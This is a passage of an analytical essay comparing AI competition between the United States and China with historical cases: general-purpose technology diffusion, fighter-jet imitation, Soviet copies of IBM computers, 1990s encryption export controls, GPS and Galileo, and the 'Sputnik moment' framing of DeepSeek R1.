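Those who put adoption first rely most on the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, lead to further inventions and can be used in many industries. He argues that a country gains economic leadership by spreading such a technology through many industries over decades. In the more familiar account, leadership goes to the country that dominates a few new industries and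 earns large early profits from them.

| Period | What happened | What the leading-industry account emphasises | What Ding emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780 to 1840 | Britain pulled ahead | Cotton textiles and other fast-growing industries | Iron machinery, which many trades adopted |
| About 1870 to 1914 | The United States overtook Britain | New industries such as chemicals and electrical equipment | Machine tools and interchangeable parts |
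| About 1960 to 2000 | Japan did not overtake the United States | Japan's strength in consumer electronics and memory chips | Wider use of computers in the United States |

The second and third cases fit the familiar account least well. Germany led in chemicals before 1914, but the United States became the largest and most productive industrial economy. In the 1980s, Japan led in several of the industries that were supposed to decide the contest, but it did not overtake the United States.

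Ding attributes the differences to skills. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a new technology to local jobs, with common standards and training so that a method learned in one firm works in another. British workshops had many mechanics, American colleges taught engineering widely, and American universities created computer science departments faster than Japanese ones. His theory therefore combines talent and adoption, but it depends on a broad pool of engineers rather than a few hundred elite researchers. In a separate statistical analysis, he found that countries with more training in software engineering tended to adopt computers faster.

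Other scholars explain the same events differently. George Modelski and William Thompson's *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996) connects the rise of major powers to bursts of growth in new industries. Stephen Broadberry's *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (1998) finds that both countries overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and raising productivity in services, with manufacturing contributing little. If Broadberry is right, machine tools may explain why American factories were productive but not why the whole economy moved ahead. The United States also had a huge domestic market and cheap natural resources.

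Japan's slowdown after 1990 also followed the collapse of a property and share bubble, and its population was ageing. Ding's three cases cannot isolate the effect of computer skills from these other factors. They are better evidence that leading in a few glamorous industries isn't enough than that widespread skills were decisive.

How well the theory applies to AI depends on how fast AI spreads. In Ding's cases the gains took decades, and if AI follows the same pattern, a lead of a few months in the best model would hardly matter. If AI agents can soon do much of the work of adapting software to new jobs, AI could spread faster, and inference compute would matter more. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading technologies than at producing them, whereas Klaassen and McDonald see deployment as China's strength.

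### Copied fighters and copied computers

Catching up in AI takes months, but in advanced weapons it often takes decades. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become harder to imitate as they have grown more complex. A modern fighter contains huge numbers of parts that affect one another, and much of the knowledge needed to make them work together stays with experienced teams and can't be learned from stolen blueprints.

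Gilli and Gilli compare two cases. Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a new type of battleship, in 1906, and Germany had its first ship of that type in service by 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017. Gilli and Gilli think Chinese engineers still had serious trouble matching the American aircraft, especially its engines, despite extensive espionage. But China's aircraft industry started out much weaker than Germany's shipbuilding industry was in 1906, so the greater complexity of stealth fighters may not explain all of the difference.

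Gilli and Gilli's argument applies better to AI chips than to AI models. Huawei cannot make up for missing lithography machines by reading papers, and advanced chipmaking depends on the kind of experience they describe. But a follower can download an open model or distil a closed one, whereas engineers cannot learn to build a jet engine just by observing it in flight.

The Soviet Union had a different problem with IBM computers, which it copied successfully but late. IBM announced its System/360 family in 1964. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) describes how the Soviet Union and its allies built a compatible family, which gave them access to the many programs written for IBM machines. The first of these computers appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had introduced the System/360's successor.

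Some Soviet designers, including Sergei Lebedev, opposed the decision to copy because they thought their own designs were better. But the Soviet Union was already short of good components and software, which was partly why it copied, so copying alone doesn't explain why it stayed behind. Soviet firms also had little incentive to use computers well. The comparison with China fails on copying, because Chinese AI developers also do original work, but it holds better for software. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, noted that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

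### What happened when Washington restricted access

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, as a military export. Woodward and Rogoyski use this case to warn that controls on software tend to fail. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared working code, and companies complained that they were losing business. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

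The rules mostly limited key length. Exporters could generally sell products with 40-bit keys, which have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found one in three and a half hours by trying values on a network of university computers. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many to search this way. As late as 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export keys, so attackers could exploit a weakness left by the controls.

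An encryption program is small, easy to copy and runs on any computer. Published AI weights are just as easy to copy, so the comparison with encryption is a reasonable guide to what happens when a government tries to recall an open model. It applies poorly to controls on chips, which are physical goods that few companies can make, or on a closed model that the developer keeps on its own servers.

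GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is closer to a closed model because the United States runs the service itself. The American military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, Russia revive its GLONASS system and China build BeiDou, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. They fear that the June 2026 licensing order against Anthropic will cause similar duplication.

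Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* uses GPS to make almost the opposite argument. He describes it as a military system that international collaboration turned into a tool for everyone, and he wants AI to develop the same way. GPS did become one, but three other powers still decided to build their own systems.

European governments wanted Galileo partly because they feared American control and partly because they expected it to bring contracts and new industries. They approved its development in 2002, and it offered its first services in 2016. Europe could take that long because a navigation signal is useful even if a rival's is slightly better, but a sovereign AI model that arrived 14 years late would be worthless. Galileo also cost a small fraction of Leicht's estimate for a frontier AI project. The precedent therefore helps explain why allies might want their own AI system, but it is weaker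 evidence that they could build one.

### Sputnik and the choice of comparison

A few days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compare such remarks with Chinese state media and online discussion in both countries. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, celebrated R1 for coming out of nowhere and putting China in the lead. American officials took DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips as evidence that chips had got past export controls, while Xinhua took it as evidence that the controls had failed.

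Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps governments justify spending and restrictions, and that people then cite the results as proof of a race. They studied what people said about DeepSeek, so their evidence can't settle how close its models were to the American ones. Tests of the models are better evidence of that.

Sputnik is still a poor comparison for R1. The Soviet Union launched a satellite before the United States did, while DeepSeek released a model close to one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. After Sputnik, the US government expanded student aid and science education and funded about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Politicians who call something a Sputnik moment are usually asking for a similar response before anyone has worked out what the event means.

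The causes of the missile gap and the late forecast of the Soviet bomb are the best documented. Analysts recorded their estimates and reasoning before they knew the answer, and the government later released many of the papers, so historians can see which assumptions failed. Historians have also documented why the encryption controls failed. They have established that Europeans feared losing GPS, but not how much that fear motivated them compared with the hope of new industries.

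Ding and the Gillis try to isolate a cause, but they rely on only a few cases, which have other plausible explanations. Most of the facts about German specialists and Soviet computers are well established, but the effect of either on the wider contest is much harder to measure.

The Manhattan Project is the comparison people most freely choose to suit their conclusions. Wright uses it to support an urgent national effort, Burnham and Fixler use it to support patient research funding, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses it to warn against racing a rival who may not be racing. Each picks a different part of the project, so the comparison doesn't show which policy is best. "Sputnik moment" is an even weaker comparison because it describes alarm without identifying a cause to compare.
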